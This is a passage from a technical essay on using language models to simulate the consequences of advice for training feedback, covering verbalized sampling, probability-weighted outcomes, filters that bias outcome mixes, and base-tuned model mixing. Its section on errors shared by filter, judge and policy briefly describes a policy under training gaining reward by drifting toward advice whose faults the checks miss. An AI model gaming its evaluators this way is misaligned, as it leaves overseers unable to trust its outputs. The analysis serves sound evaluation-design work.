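Asking for a plain list produced more than 90% of the improvement for short answers and jokes, but for poems and stories most of it came only when the prompt also asked for probabilities. The ratings come from only ten topics and one model per task, so this difference could be partly luck. Still, an account of a consequence is more like a story than a die roll, which is a reason to keep asking for probabilities even if a program later ignores them.

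Only the last row involves training. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition math problems with each method, then trained three small Qwen models on them. The Qwen models averaged 32.8% before training, less after training on problems written one per call, and more after training on problems from verbalized sampling. Repetitive simulated data can evidently harm a model that learns from it, although these math problems had no probabilities that could be right or wrong.

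Outside work supports asking for many answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models with a prompt that asks for as many valid answers as possible. In a comparison of prompt templates, requesting all the answers in a single prompt gave a more diverse set than requesting one or two per call. The paper's measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest total that the same number of answers could reach. It doesn't account for how probable the answers are, so the result isn't evidence that stated probabilities are accurate.

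Liu and colleagues mainly studied how to choose a model for each question. On questions from real chatbot users, the best single model reached a coverage of 23.8%, while picking the best model for each question with hindsight would have reached 33.0%. A program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%. Different models therefore miss different answers, so a developer might find omitted consequences by asking a second model. However, splitting the answers between the two best models raised coverage to 25.6% on the chatbot questions but lowered it from 47.0% to 45.6% on a curated set.

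### Recovered diversity and model size

Zhang and colleagues' estimate that verbalized sampling restores 66.8% of diversity comes from poems written by one model, Llama 3.1 70B, at the tuning stages that turned it into Tülu 3. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity of the poems' embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. With single requests, the score was 20.8% after supervised tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's score, compared with 23.8% for single requests.

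A base model writes each poem without seeing the others, while a tuned model writing a list can make each poem different from the last. Some of the measured diversity may therefore come from avoiding repetition, so the result doesn't show that the method recovers two thirds of a base model's outcomes, or that it recovers them in the right proportions. Avoiding repetition can be a fault in a consequence simulator, because if nine clients in ten pay, nine in ten simulated outcomes should show the client paying.

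Zhang and colleagues also report that stronger models benefit more, with diversity gains on poems 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller versions. With the standard prompt, the large models gained more on average, but GPT-4.1 gained only 4.6 points against 6.4 for GPT-4.1-mini, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 14.8 against 6.2 for Flash. The trend is clearer for VS-CoT, where both large models gained at least 15 points and both small ones 7 or less. But Llama 3.1 70B, whose poems received the lowest quality scores, gained 15.6 points with the standard prompt. The quality of its poems fell further, from 48.7 to 41.5 out of 100.

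Liu and colleagues found no advantage for size either. The best single model on their chatbot questions was OLMo-2 1B, one of the smallest in the pool. It produced 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, though on average its answers were worse than those of a randomly chosen model. For simulating consequences, where the probabilities also have to be right, a larger model still seems safer.

### Factual accuracy and safety

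A more varied list is of little use if the added items are false. Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each. Verbalized sampling did not reduce accuracy: the model's top answer was correct 31.0% of the time with single requests, 32.9% with verbalized sampling and 34.8% with VS-CoT. But the correct answer was among the five candidates for only 44.8% of the questions, compared with 43.0% for five separate requests. SimpleQA questions are hard, and a model that doesn't know the answer won't find it by listing more guesses. The same applies to predicting a consequence that the model knows nothing about.

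The check tests whether answers are true, but not whether answers given a 30% probability are correct 30% of the time, which a weighted average of outcomes requires.

Zhang and colleagues also report that verbalized sampling doesn't compromise safety. This is good for an assistant but can be a drawback in a simulator, because a model that still refuses harmful requests may also refuse to describe what happened to someone who followed dangerous advice.

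### Where single answers lose their variety

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models lose variety token by token as they write. They cite verbalized sampling but don't test it. They found that GPT-5.5 usually answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, so the problem persists in recent models.

They say a model has poor *order calibration* if it ranks some invalid next tokens above valid ones, and poor *shape calibration* if it ranks them properly but puts nearly all the probability on a few. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to name a random state, it ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones. Keeping only as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones removed every invalid answer and, at a suitable temperature, allowed an even spread over the states. This cutoff requires knowing the number of valid tokens in advance.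 Without it, a higher temperature moved probability to nonsense before the states evened out. This fits the idea behind verbalized sampling, since the model had all the alternatives available but rarely sampled them.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that losses of diversity multiply as text gets longer. Their diversity score is the effective number of valid outputs divided by the total number. Suppose each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the one ranked above it, and all valid tokens rank first. The upper limit on the score then comes closer to halving at each point where the text could branch as the validity requirement gets stricter. Ten halvings would reduce the limit to about 0.1%. Real models don't follow this formula exactly, but it illustrates why ten long accounts can share an ending even when each sentence seems to leave several possibilities open.

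The score isn't a suitable target for a consequence simulator because it treats every valid output as equally desirable. A perfect simulator of a 90/10 split would score 0.69, and one that wrongly produced 50/50 would score 1. However, the result about length suggests asking the model for outcomes as short labels first and having it write the accounts afterward. A label such as "never pays" has few branching points, and once the program has fixed the label, any drift in the account back to the typical ending can be detected.

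### A procedure for weighted outcomes

This invented prompt applies the method to the freelancer who starts a large job without a contract:

```
A freelance designer started a large job for a new client
without a written contract. They had agreed on a price.

List four ways this could have ended for the designer, one
per line. No two of them should be able to happen together.
Include unwelcome endings if they are possible.

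After each, give the percentage of such cases that end this
way. Add a fifth line, "anything else", with the percentage
of cases that the four lines leave out.
```

As with a base model, the prompt leaves out the conversation with the policy. The program then does the following:

1. It reads the labels and percentages, and merges any two labels that describe the same ending.
2. It divides each percentage by their total, so that they add up to 100%.
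3. It has the model write a short account for each label, if the judge needs one.
4. The judge scores each outcome on a scale that reflects the size of the loss.
5. The program multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results.

If pᵢ is the stated probability of outcome i and vᵢ its score, the value of the advice is Σ pᵢvᵢ / Σ pᵢ. Suppose the model's percentages add up to 125:

| Outcome | Stated | Normalized | Score | Contribution |
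|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays in full, on time | 75% | 60% | +1 | +0.60 |
| Client pays in full, months late | 25% | 20% | +0.5 | +0.10 |
| Client pays half | 10% | 8% | −9 | −0.72 |
| Client never pays | 5% | 4% | −20 | −0.80 |
| Anything else | 10% | 8% | unknown | unknown |

The four named outcomes contribute −0.82 to the large job's expected value. The alternative, a small job that pays in advance, is certain to be worth 0.2. For the large job to match that, the unnamed outcomes would have to be worth 12.75 on average, far more than any named outcome. The program can therefore choose the small job without identifying the unnamed outcomes.

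But if the model had named only the two good outcomes, at 60% and 20%, and left 20% for everything else, the named outcomes would contribute +0.70. The large job would then be better than the small one if the remainder averaged above −2.5, and worse if it averaged below. The program should then ask the model what the remainder consists of. Dropping the remainder and dividing by the other 80% would value the large job at +0.88, which would be a mistake because it assumes that the unnamed outcomes are, on average, as good as the named ones.

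Comparing single draws favors the risky job most of the time because that job usually ends well. The weighted average avoids this problem. It also includes a 4% outcome in every evaluation, whereas 20 independent accounts would miss it 44% of the time.

### Rare outcomes and the tail prompt

The version of verbalized sampling that prompts the model for low-probability outcomes seems useful for finding rare disasters, but a developer who treats those outcomes as typical will make the policy far too cautious.

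Suppose the remainder in the example turns out to be clients who cancel halfway and pay for the work done, with a score of 0. The full average is then −0.82. A prompt that allows only outcomes below 10% returns half payment (8%), no payment (4%) and cancellation (8%). These add up to 20%, so normalizing multiplies each by five. The chance of no payment becomes 20%, and the average becomes

0.4 × (−9) + 0.2 × (−20) + 0.4 × 0 = −7.6.

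Normalizing also discards the total probability of the three outcomes. If each were ten times rarer, the tail prompt would still give −7.6, but the job would be worth about +0.71 and would be the better choice, assuming the same ratio of on-time to late payment among the other clients.

Multiplying the tail average by the tail's total probability and adding back the contribution of the common outcomes corrects the error. In the original case, −7.6 × 0.2 = −1.52, and the two kinds of full payment contribute 0.70, so the total is again −0.82. In practice, it is simpler to use the tail prompt only to find outcomes. The program adds them to the ordinary list, prompts the model for the probabilities of the combined list without any limit, and normalizes once.

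Asking for the probabilities again is safer than reusing those from the tail prompt, because the limit in that prompt encourages small numbers. The model could meet the limit by giving "the customer pays promptly" a probability of 9%, or by splitting it into payment by card and payment by bank transfer. For whole texts, the limit has little literal meaning, since any particular story has a probability close to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the limit increased diversity with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The limit seems to control how unusual the responses are, which is useful for fiction but provides little information about how often outcomes occur.

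### Errors that normalizing doesn't remove

The OptimismBench results suggest that many models state too high a probability for whatever outcome the question names. Dividing each probability by the total doesn't correct this if the excess is similar for every outcome. Suppose the true probabilities are 98% paid and 2% unpaid, and a model adds 5 percentage points to each. If the program accepts figures above 100%, the model states 103% and 7%, which normalize to 93.6% and 6.4%. On the simple scale of +1 for payment and −20 for none, this lowers the job's value from 0.58 to −0.34 and reverses the ranking.

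Under the same assumption, splitting an outcome into several lines raises its total probability. If the true rate of non-payment is 10%, a single line for it comes to 13.6% after normalizing, while three lines (the client goes bankrupt, disputes the work or disappears) total 20.8%. A developer should therefore use the same categories for both pieces of advice where possible, and check a decisive figure by asking for the probability of the opposite outcome in a separate call.

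An outcome that appears neither on the list nor in the remainder gets a weight of zero, however much it matters. Longer lists leave out fewer outcomes. However, Zhang and colleagues found that asking for more candidates increased diversity but lowered quality when a single reply had to contain too many. They used five for most tasks and 20 for short answers. On the 40 open questions, about 4% of the answers from verbalized sampling were wrong, compared with almost none from single requests. In a list of consequences, one invented catastrophe with a probability of 1% and a score of −100 lowers the average by one point.

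The outcomes in one reply aren't independent, because the model generates each line based on the ones before it. The weighted average doesn't require independence, provided the probabilities are right. But five outcomes in one reply don't count as five separate observations, and if five calls return nearly the same list, as GPT-4o's did for Jang and colleagues, they don't independently confirm it. Rewording the prompt between calls and averaging the probabilities at least shows how much they depend on the wording.

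Harmful outcomes are particularly difficult because a tuned model may refuse to answer or leave them out. A refusal is easy to notice, but a list that omits the overdose still looks plausible, and normalizing spreads the missing probability over the harmless outcomes. Tuned models can also produce successes when asked for failures. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for convincing but incorrect solutions to school math problems, one at a time, only 34% of the answers were incorrect, compared with 89% under VS-CoT. Listing can thus make it easier to get failures from a tuned model, at least when the failures are harmless. For dangerous advice, the developer can write the known harms into the list in neutral terms and ask only for their probabilities, so that the model doesn't have to generate the harms itself.

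## Pipelines in which a base model generates and a tuned model filters or scores

A base model can write varied accounts of what happened to the freelancer, but some will turn into web forms, contradict themselves or contain offensive text. Tuned models are good at spotting these problems, so an obvious approach is to have the base model write and the tuned model check. But the tuned model can then narrow the range of outcomes again. If it rejects accounts with unpaid invoices somewhat too often, it can cancel the whole benefit of using a base model.

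### Three separate jobs

| Job | Question for the tuned model | What happens to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence check | Does the record report an outcome without contradicting itself or the stated facts? | The program discards it if the answer is no |
| Harm check | Does it contain usable instructions, abuse or personal details? | The tuned model removes the passage and keeps the outcome |
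| Scoring | How good was this outcome for the user? | The judge gives it a number |

Using a single prompt to judge whether an account is "good" would merge these jobs. An accurate account of an overdose may be coherent, unpleasant to read and describe a very bad outcome for the user. The pipeline should keep the account, remove the dose and give the outcome a low score. With a single quality rating, the program would probably discard it.

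The judge has to see the conversation because it is rating the policy's advice, but the coherence check should see only the record. If the check's prompt also included the policy's promise that the battery lasts all day, the check might reject a dead battery as a contradiction, and training would then reward the policy for making promises.

### The pipeline as an algorithm

```
Input: record prompt (facts, needs, action; no conversation),
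       the conversation, number of outcomes n, limit on tries m

repeat n times:
    repeat up to m times:
        account  = base model continues the record prompt
        category = outcome field of the account
        ok       = tuned model: is the account coherent?
        log category and ok
        if ok, stop trying
    if no account passed, log a failure and skip to the next one
    edited = tuned model removes harmful detail, keeps the outcome
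    score  = judge rates the outcome, given conversation and edited

value of the advice = average of the scores
compare the acceptance rates of the categories in the log
```

The limit m stops the program from endlessly retrying a prompt that keeps failing. The program averages the scores before comparing two pieces of advice, because comparing single outcomes favors gambles with rare losses. The log has to include the rejected accounts so that a developer can later see what the filter removed.

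### Filters and rewriters in existing pipelines

The closest real case comes from research on simulated survey respondents. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had three base models write life stories as interview transcripts. The researchers avoided chat models because chat models tend toward one cautious, professional voice. The base model answered a fixed set of open questions one at a time, with all its earlier answers in the prompt, and the stories averaged about 2,500 tokens.

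Texts of that length often contained errors. A speaker born and raised in California might later claim to have always lived in another state, and some answers ended with a sound credit from a website or a piece of computer code. Kang and colleagues had a tuned model, such as GPT-4o, check each answer and drew a new one after each rejection. The model rejected only strict factual inconsistencies and obviously foreign text, such as repeated questions, comments from other speakers and code. They did not constrain what the answers expressed. Automating the check let them produce 40,000 stories, whereas an earlier method had relied on people to remove the bad ones.

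Models that answered political surveys with these stories in the prompt matched the distribution of human answers up to 87% more closely than earlier methods. The improvement comes from the whole method, including the longer stories, so it doesn't show that the filter preserved the variety of lives. But the filter's narrow criterion is a good one to use in a consequence simulator. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) follows the same procedure and describes the critic as removing "low-quality generations". That may be a looser description of the same check, but as an actual instruction it would be riskier, because the tuned model would have to decide what counts as quality.

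A tuned model can also rewrite the accounts. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) used a base model to draft training examples, including school math problems, and a tuned model to improve each draft while keeping its concept. Rewriting barely changed how similar the examples were to each other. A small Llama model trained on the math problems reached a test accuracy of 29.8% when a base model wrote the drafts and 25.4% when a tuned model wrote both the drafts and the revisions. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, the figures were 35.8% and 30.8%. The variety evidently has to come from the drafts.

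Rewriting is riskier for consequences than for math. A tuned model can correct the base model's arithmetic mistakes, but an unpaid invoice is a valid outcome that should survive rewriting. A rewriter told to make accounts more realistic might have the client pay after all. The similarity measure that Zhu and colleagues used could easily miss this, because changing "never paid" to "paid" leaves most of the text as it was. The freelancer's advice A has a 10% chance of a −20 loss, and its ranking against a sure 0.2 reverses once the rewriter converts about 62% of those losses into payments. The program can catch such changes by comparing the outcome category before and after rewriting.

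*Think Less, Label Better* (2025) gives some idea of how much of a base model's output may have to be discarded. It compares three ways of generating questions and answers about telecommunications faults, and reports a "generation ratio" of 3.4% for a base model alone, 76.9% for a tuned model alone and 33.6% for a combination of the two. If the ratio is the share of attempts that yielded a usable item, the base model needed about 29 attempts per item and the combination about three. The base model was Qwen3-14B and the tuned one Qwen3-8B, so they differed in size as well as tuning.

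### How a filter changes the spread of outcomes

Let p(y) be the probability that the base model writes an account with outcome y, and a(y) the probability that the filter accepts such an account. A single attempt produces an accepted account of outcome y with probability p(y)a(y), and an accepted account of any kind with probability Z = Σ p(y)a(y). If the program retries until an account passes, the probability that the survivor has outcome y is

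p(y)a(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(y)a(y) / Z.

The surviving distribution is therefore proportional to p(y)·a(y). Suppose the filter accepts 90% of the accounts in which the freelancer gets paid and 30% of those in which the client never pays:

| Outcome | Base model, p(y) | Acceptance, a(y) | Product | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays (+1) | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 96.4% |
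| Client never pays (−20) | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 3.6% |

Advice A's average rises from −1.1 to 1 − 21 × 0.0357 = 0.25, which is above the 0.2 of the safe job, so the judge now prefers the wrong advice. (The acceptance rates are invented, and this calculation and the others about the freelancer are original.)

Only the ratio of the two acceptance rates affects the share of losses in the filtered text. A strict filter that accepts 9% of both kinds of account wastes a lot of text but leaves the share of losses at 10%. The ranking reverses when the filter accepts losses at less than about 36% of the rate for other outcomes. This is hard to detect from the overall acceptance rate, which is 84% in the example and would be 90% if the filter treated both outcomes alike. When filters run in sequence, their ratios multiply. If the coherence check accepts losses at 60% of the rate for other outcomes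 and a harm filter does so at 55%, the combined ratio is 33%, which is low enough to reverse the ranking even though neither filter would do so alone.

If a filter accepts each account y with probability a(y), the accepted accounts follow a distribution proportional to π₀(y)·a(y), where π₀ is the base model's distribution. The optimum of preference training is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), so the filter has the same effect on the outcomes as training the base model to that optimum with a reward of β log a(y). A developer who avoids a tuned generator but adds a tuned filter may therefore be applying the same preferences at a later step.

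The wording of the filter prompt strongly affects the spread of outcomes. Suppose the tuned model is prompted to judge how plausible each account is, and it accepts outcomes in proportion to its own probabilities for them. If tuning has squared the base model's odds against an unpaid invoice, from 9 to 1 up to 81 to 1, the accepted accounts will have odds of 9 × 81 = 729 to 1. The unpaid invoice then appears in 0.14% of accepted accounts, compared with 1.2% if the tuned model had written them alone, so combining the two models makes the collapse worse.

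Keeping only the best of several accounts removes even more losses. If the program draws four accounts and the tuned model always ranks paid invoices higher, the program keeps a loss only when all four accounts are losses, which happens once in 10,000 times.

A result from Zhu and colleagues hints that tuned models may reject unusual outcomes more often. To measure quality, they mixed one synthetic item with three real ones and asked a strong tuned model which was of lower quality. Random guessing would miss the synthetic item 75% of the time, but for some datasets the miss rate was well above that, so the model was picking real items more often than chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it mistook less common real items for synthetic ones. If they are right, a filter that looks for realistic text will reject some real but less typical cases. But they didn't test this explanation, and uncommon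 items aren't necessarily unwelcome. None of these studies directly tests for a bias against bad outcomes by comparing acceptance rates for equally coherent accounts with good and bad endings.

### Correcting for the filter

Limiting the filter to coherence, as Kang and colleagues did, removes the most obvious source of bias but doesn't guarantee that all outcomes are accepted at the same rate. The filter may reject an account of a client who was reliable for years and then vanished as contradictory, although this does happen. Longer accounts are also more likely to be rejected, as they are under a length limit. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing a real contradiction, a perfect checker will accept 82% of ten-sentence accounts and 60% of 25-sentence accounts. If losses make up 10% of the accounts and take 25 sentences each, while other outcomes take ten, filtering reduces the share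 of losses to 7.6%.

A developer should therefore audit acceptance by type of outcome. Among 1,000 raw accounts, about 100 will contain the unpaid invoice, enough to estimate an acceptance rate of 30% with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. An outcome with a probability of 1% would appear in only about ten accounts, and the standard error would be about 14 points. For rare outcomes, the developer can write the outcome into the record and have the base model complete the notes, which yields as many examples as the audit needs. The audit still can't cover outcomes that nobody thought to list, and if a tuned model assigns the categories, its mistakes may hide the bias.

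Once the acceptance rates are known, the program can weight each surviving account by 1/a(y). In the example, the products 0.81 and 0.03 become 0.81/0.9 = 0.90 and 0.03/0.3 = 0.10, which restores the original split. This works on average, but weighting can't add an outcome that is missing from the sample. Twenty surviving accounts have a 48% chance of containing no unpaid invoice, compared with 12% for twenty unfiltered accounts. An outcome that the filter never accepts will be missing from every sample, so weighting can't recover it.

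Weighting also restores outcomes that the filter was right to remove. Suppose only 2% of clients fail to pay, so advice A is worth 0.58 and is the better choice. The base model writes a loss in 8% of its accounts, but three quarters of these contradict the record, for instance because the client had already paid in advance. A good filter removes them, which leaves losses in about 2.1% of the remaining accounts. Weighting by 1/a(y) raises that share back to 8%, which lowers A's average to −0.68 and makes A look like the worse choice. Before weighting, someone has to read a sample of the rejected losses and decide whether each outcome was impossible or just badly described.

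Redacting harmful text is better than rejecting it because redaction keeps the outcome in the sample. But the tuned model may also soften the outcome. If it turns a ruined business into "a difficult few months", the judge may score the loss at −5 instead of −20. A's average is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the judge again prefers the risky job, although the loss appears in exactly 10% of the accounts. Any score above −7 would have this effect. An AI judge can avoid the problem by scoring the unredacted text. If people do the judging, the program can attach a plain statement of the loss, such as the amount unpaid, that the tuned model isn't allowed to edit.

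A stronger protection is to take the weight of each outcome category from the base model's probabilities, as with the laptop record, and to filter only the notes. If the filter rejects the notes, the program draws new ones for the same category. The unpaid invoice keeps its 10% weight however often the filter rejects its notes. A low acceptance rate only adds attempts, and at 30% the program needs an average of about 3.3 per account. Kang and colleagues' procedure has a similar property, since rejecting one interview answer leaves the earlier answers in place.

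The filter can still distort the mix of outcomes within a category. Suppose half of the unpaid invoices cost the freelancer 5 and the other half 35, for an average of 20. If only the milder accounts pass the filter, an unpaid invoice is scored as −5 instead of −20, and the ranking reverses as it does with softened text. Finer categories help if the base model's probabilities for them are reliable.

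### Choosing between the models word by word

Instead of checking finished accounts, a program can combine the two models while they write. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, released such a method, BACo, in November 2025 and presented it at ICML the next year. At each step, a simple rule called a router chooses one of the models to supply the next token:

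P(next token) = w · P_base + (1 − w) · P_tuned, where w is 0 or 1.

The best router uses the tuned model for punctuation and formatting. For other tokens, it uses the base model if that model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold γ, and the tuned model otherwise. This rule assumes that low confidence marks a place where several continuations are reasonable. With a higher γ, the base model writes more of the text. The router can switch models only between words. The tuned model always supplies the first token, and the text can end only where the end marker is the tuned model's most likely token.

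Wang and colleagues wanted to address a trade-off between diversity and quality, which Llama-3-8B illustrates. Ten answers from the base model fell into an average of 8.13 groups by meaning, and a reward model gave them a mean quality score of 1.28. For the tuned version, the figures were 2.58 groups and 7.62. They compared methods by varying each one's settings, plotting diversity against quality and measuring the area under the curve, averaged over many pairs of measures. BACo's area was 0.403, and that of the best earlier method with a comparable curve was 0.261. Replacing the base model with another tuned model almost eliminated the benefit, reducing the area on one benchmark from 0.474 to 0.014.

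Four expert annotators also preferred BACo's answers. On that benchmark, they rated its quality at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the tuned model, although the reward model scored the two almost equally (5.85 and 5.93). Automatic scores can evidently fail to reflect a difference in quality that people find large.

One of the routers was a tuned model that was prompted to judge whether the text could diverge at this point and whether the base model's proposed word was acceptable. Despite careful prompting with examples, it scored 0.278 on the same benchmark, while a router that chose at random scored 0.451. Much of the random router's score came from superficial variety in wording, but the tuned model also did worse on the measures of meaning. This result comes from one prompt on one benchmark, and judging a single word differs from judging a complete account. Still, it is a reason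 not to assume that a tuned model will recognize useful variety when asked to.

BACo's rules could cause problems in a consequence simulator. The router uses the tuned model whenever the base model's top token has a probability of γ or more. At γ = 0.8, the base model would choose the answer to a 70/30 battery question, but the tuned model would choose whether the freelancer is paid if the base model gives "paid" 90% and "unpaid" 10%, so the rare loss would not be sampled from the base model. The rule for the first token is worse, because the tuned model always supplies the answer when the prompt ends with "Need met (yes/no):".

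In a longer account, the base model writes a large share of the words at the start and a smaller share later. Wang and colleagues think this suits stories, where later passages have to stay consistent with earlier ones. But the tuned model would then usually write the ending. A developer who tried BACo for consequences should have the base model choose the outcome near the start, after a neutral opening word, and should prevent the router from giving that choice to the tuned model.

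At settings that favor more varied text, BACo also tends to stop too early. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting short texts and restarting them, but restarting also acts as a filter. If accounts of losses stop early more often than other accounts, restarting them from the beginning will make losses rarer in the final set.

### Blending probabilities

*Conformative decoding* uses both models for every token. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, first reduce the tuned model's options to the smallest set of tokens that covers 95% of its probability. They then score each remaining token x by

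γ log P_tuned(x) + (1 − γ) log P_base(x)

and convert the scores back into probabilities. At γ = 0.5, the setting they tested, the new odds are the geometric mean of the two models' odds. If the base model gives a dead battery 30% and the tuned model gives it 6%, the mixture gives it about 14%.

The cutoff prevents the base model from adding nonsense, but it also limits what the base model can restore. If the tuned model gives the dead battery 4%, the lasting battery alone covers more than 95%, so the cutoff removes the dead battery. The method therefore helps least where the tuned model has lost the most diversity. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that mixing before the cutoff increased diversity more but often produced poor text. They describe a higher γ as more diverse, but in their printed formula a higher γ gives the tuned model more weight.

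They tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 53 story prompts, with 50 stories per prompt. The gains in diversity were statistically significant but modest, and quality, as measured by precision, held steady. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose stories became no more varied within a prompt and, by a measure based on word sequences, became less varied. It had lost the least diversity in tuning, so it may have had little to regain.

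### Restoring some of the base model's layers

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) combine the base and tuned models' weights instead of their outputs. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and tuning changes the weights in all of them. Their method, *selective layer restoration*, puts the base model's weights back into one continuous block of layers and leaves the rest tuned. This produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original.

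They choose the block of layers with a simple test in which the model has to produce a random digit or letter from a stated range, such as 0 to 5. Quality is the total probability the model gives to valid answers, and diversity is the entropy of its distribution over them. Among blocks that keep at least 90% of the tuned model's quality, they take the one with the highest diversity. The search took 30 to 60 minutes per model on one graphics processor and selected layers 12–17 for Llama 3.1 8B, 12–27 for Qwen2.5 7B and 17–27 for Gemma 2 9B.

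| Average change from the tuned model | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Poems, stories and jokes, restored layers | +42.5% | −2.1% |
| Poems, stories and jokes, average of both models' weights | +27.3% | −6.0% |
| Open questions, restored layers | +112.7% (entropy of correct answers) | −1.8% (share of correct answers) |

Restoring the same number of layers at the beginning of the stack instead changed little, and restoring them at the end badly reduced Qwen's accuracy. The benefits remained when Zhang, Wang and Soh combined the method with verbalized sampling, so a developer could ask a partly restored model for a list of outcomes with probabilities. They didn't check whether the stated probabilities became more accurate, and they tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

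The selection test would need to change for a consequence simulator because it favors equal shares, which suit random digits but not an outcome with a 90/10 split. Since the search takes so little compute, a developer could rerun it with known uneven distributions and pick the block with the smallest total variation distance, perhaps giving rare outcomes extra weight.

The same objection applies to the evidence for all three ways of mixing the models. Wang, Peeperkorn and their colleagues measured how varied and how well written or correct the texts were, as did Zhang, Wang and Soh. None of them compared how often an outcome appears in the generated text with how often it happens in reality.

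### Whether the judge makes use of the outcome

Even a perfect set of simulated outcomes doesn't help if the model judging them misinterprets them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine tuned models that process images and text the option of simulating an action before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake on a grid, pushing boxes and moving objects with a robot arm. In these tasks the simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate.

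Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six models, raised it slightly for two and left one unchanged. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, performance fell further. More simulator calls were also associated with less success, though difficult tasks may cause both.

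To find out why, Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o help classify the cases. Many agents repeated actions or kept replanning. On visual questions, where the simulator was a video model, agents tended to simulate only the answer they already favored. If that answer was wrong, the simulator could produce a plausible picture of it and reinforce the error. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several hypotheses and comparing the results.

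A judge in feedback training has an easier task, because the program decides what to simulate and the judge doesn't have to plan anything. In Liang and colleagues' shop, judges who learned whether a product met the customer's requirement produced much better training data, so a tuned model can use a simple, definite outcome. The agent results suggest it may have trouble with more complicated evidence, such as twenty accounts of a freelance job with different endings. They also support scoring each outcome separately and having a program average the scores.

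A developer can test the judge by giving it the same conversation with two different endings, such as one in which the client pays and one in which the client never does. If the score is hardly lower for the second ending, the judge is still rating the advice on how it sounded. The score should also fall in proportion to the loss.

### Errors shared by filter, judge and policy

If developers use one strong chat model as the policy, filter and judge, as they will be tempted to, the same error can affect all three roles. Suppose its training makes it underestimate how often clients fail to pay. As the policy, it recommends starting work without a contract. As the filter, it rejects nonpayment as an unrealistic outcome. As the judge, it treats any unpaid invoice that gets through as bad luck that the advice couldn't have prevented. The high rate of agreement between the roles would look like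 good quality control.

If two checks each miss a certain kind of error 10% of the time, both miss it only 1% of the time when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when they fail on the same cases, so the second check adds nothing. Training makes the problem worse because the policy gains reward by moving toward advice whose faults the checks miss. None of these studies measured how often a filter, a judge and a policy fail on the same cases, so their failures could be anywhere from independent to fully shared.

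Using models from different developers should reduce the overlap. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests, tuning shifted the Llama and Qwen models in opposite directions. But most large models learn from much of the same web text, and all of them may underestimate an outcome that people rarely write about. Methods that mix a base model with its own tuned version can't avoid this problem, since the two share their pretraining. A few hundred real cases with known outcomes are a better check than another model. The developer can run these cases through the whole pipeline and check the records against the final ranking and the share of losses that remain after filtering.

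### What the combination costs

Developers can filter whole accounts using any base model with any tuned model, including a commercial one that returns only text. Mixing models at the level of tokens or layers requires more access. Restoring layers requires the weights of both versions of the same model, and conformative decoding requires token probabilities from both models. BACo has some routers that work without probabilities, but it still needs a base model to supply tokens. Outside developers are limited to filtering and scoring with flagship models that companies offer only in tuned form.

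BACo needs up to twice the computation per token. In a test on one GPU, it took 22.9 seconds per answer and used 29.2 GiB of memory, while the tuned model alone took 9.8 seconds and used 15.1 GiB. Wang and colleagues expect better engineering to reduce the time. They say they designed the method for open-ended writing, not for high-stakes or safety-critical uses. They also warn that more diverse output may include more harmful text unless the developer adds safeguards.

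The number of calls in the filtering pipeline depends mostly on how many outcomes the judge needs. The earlier example of 11,000 comparisons needed 440,000 accounts. If the filter accepts half of the drafts, the base model has to write 880,000, the coherence check reads all of them, and the harm check and the judge each read the 440,000 accepted drafts. That makes 2.64 million calls. If the program instead reads the probabilities of two outcome categories and generates one account for each, the total is about 286,000 calls, including those that read the probabilities.
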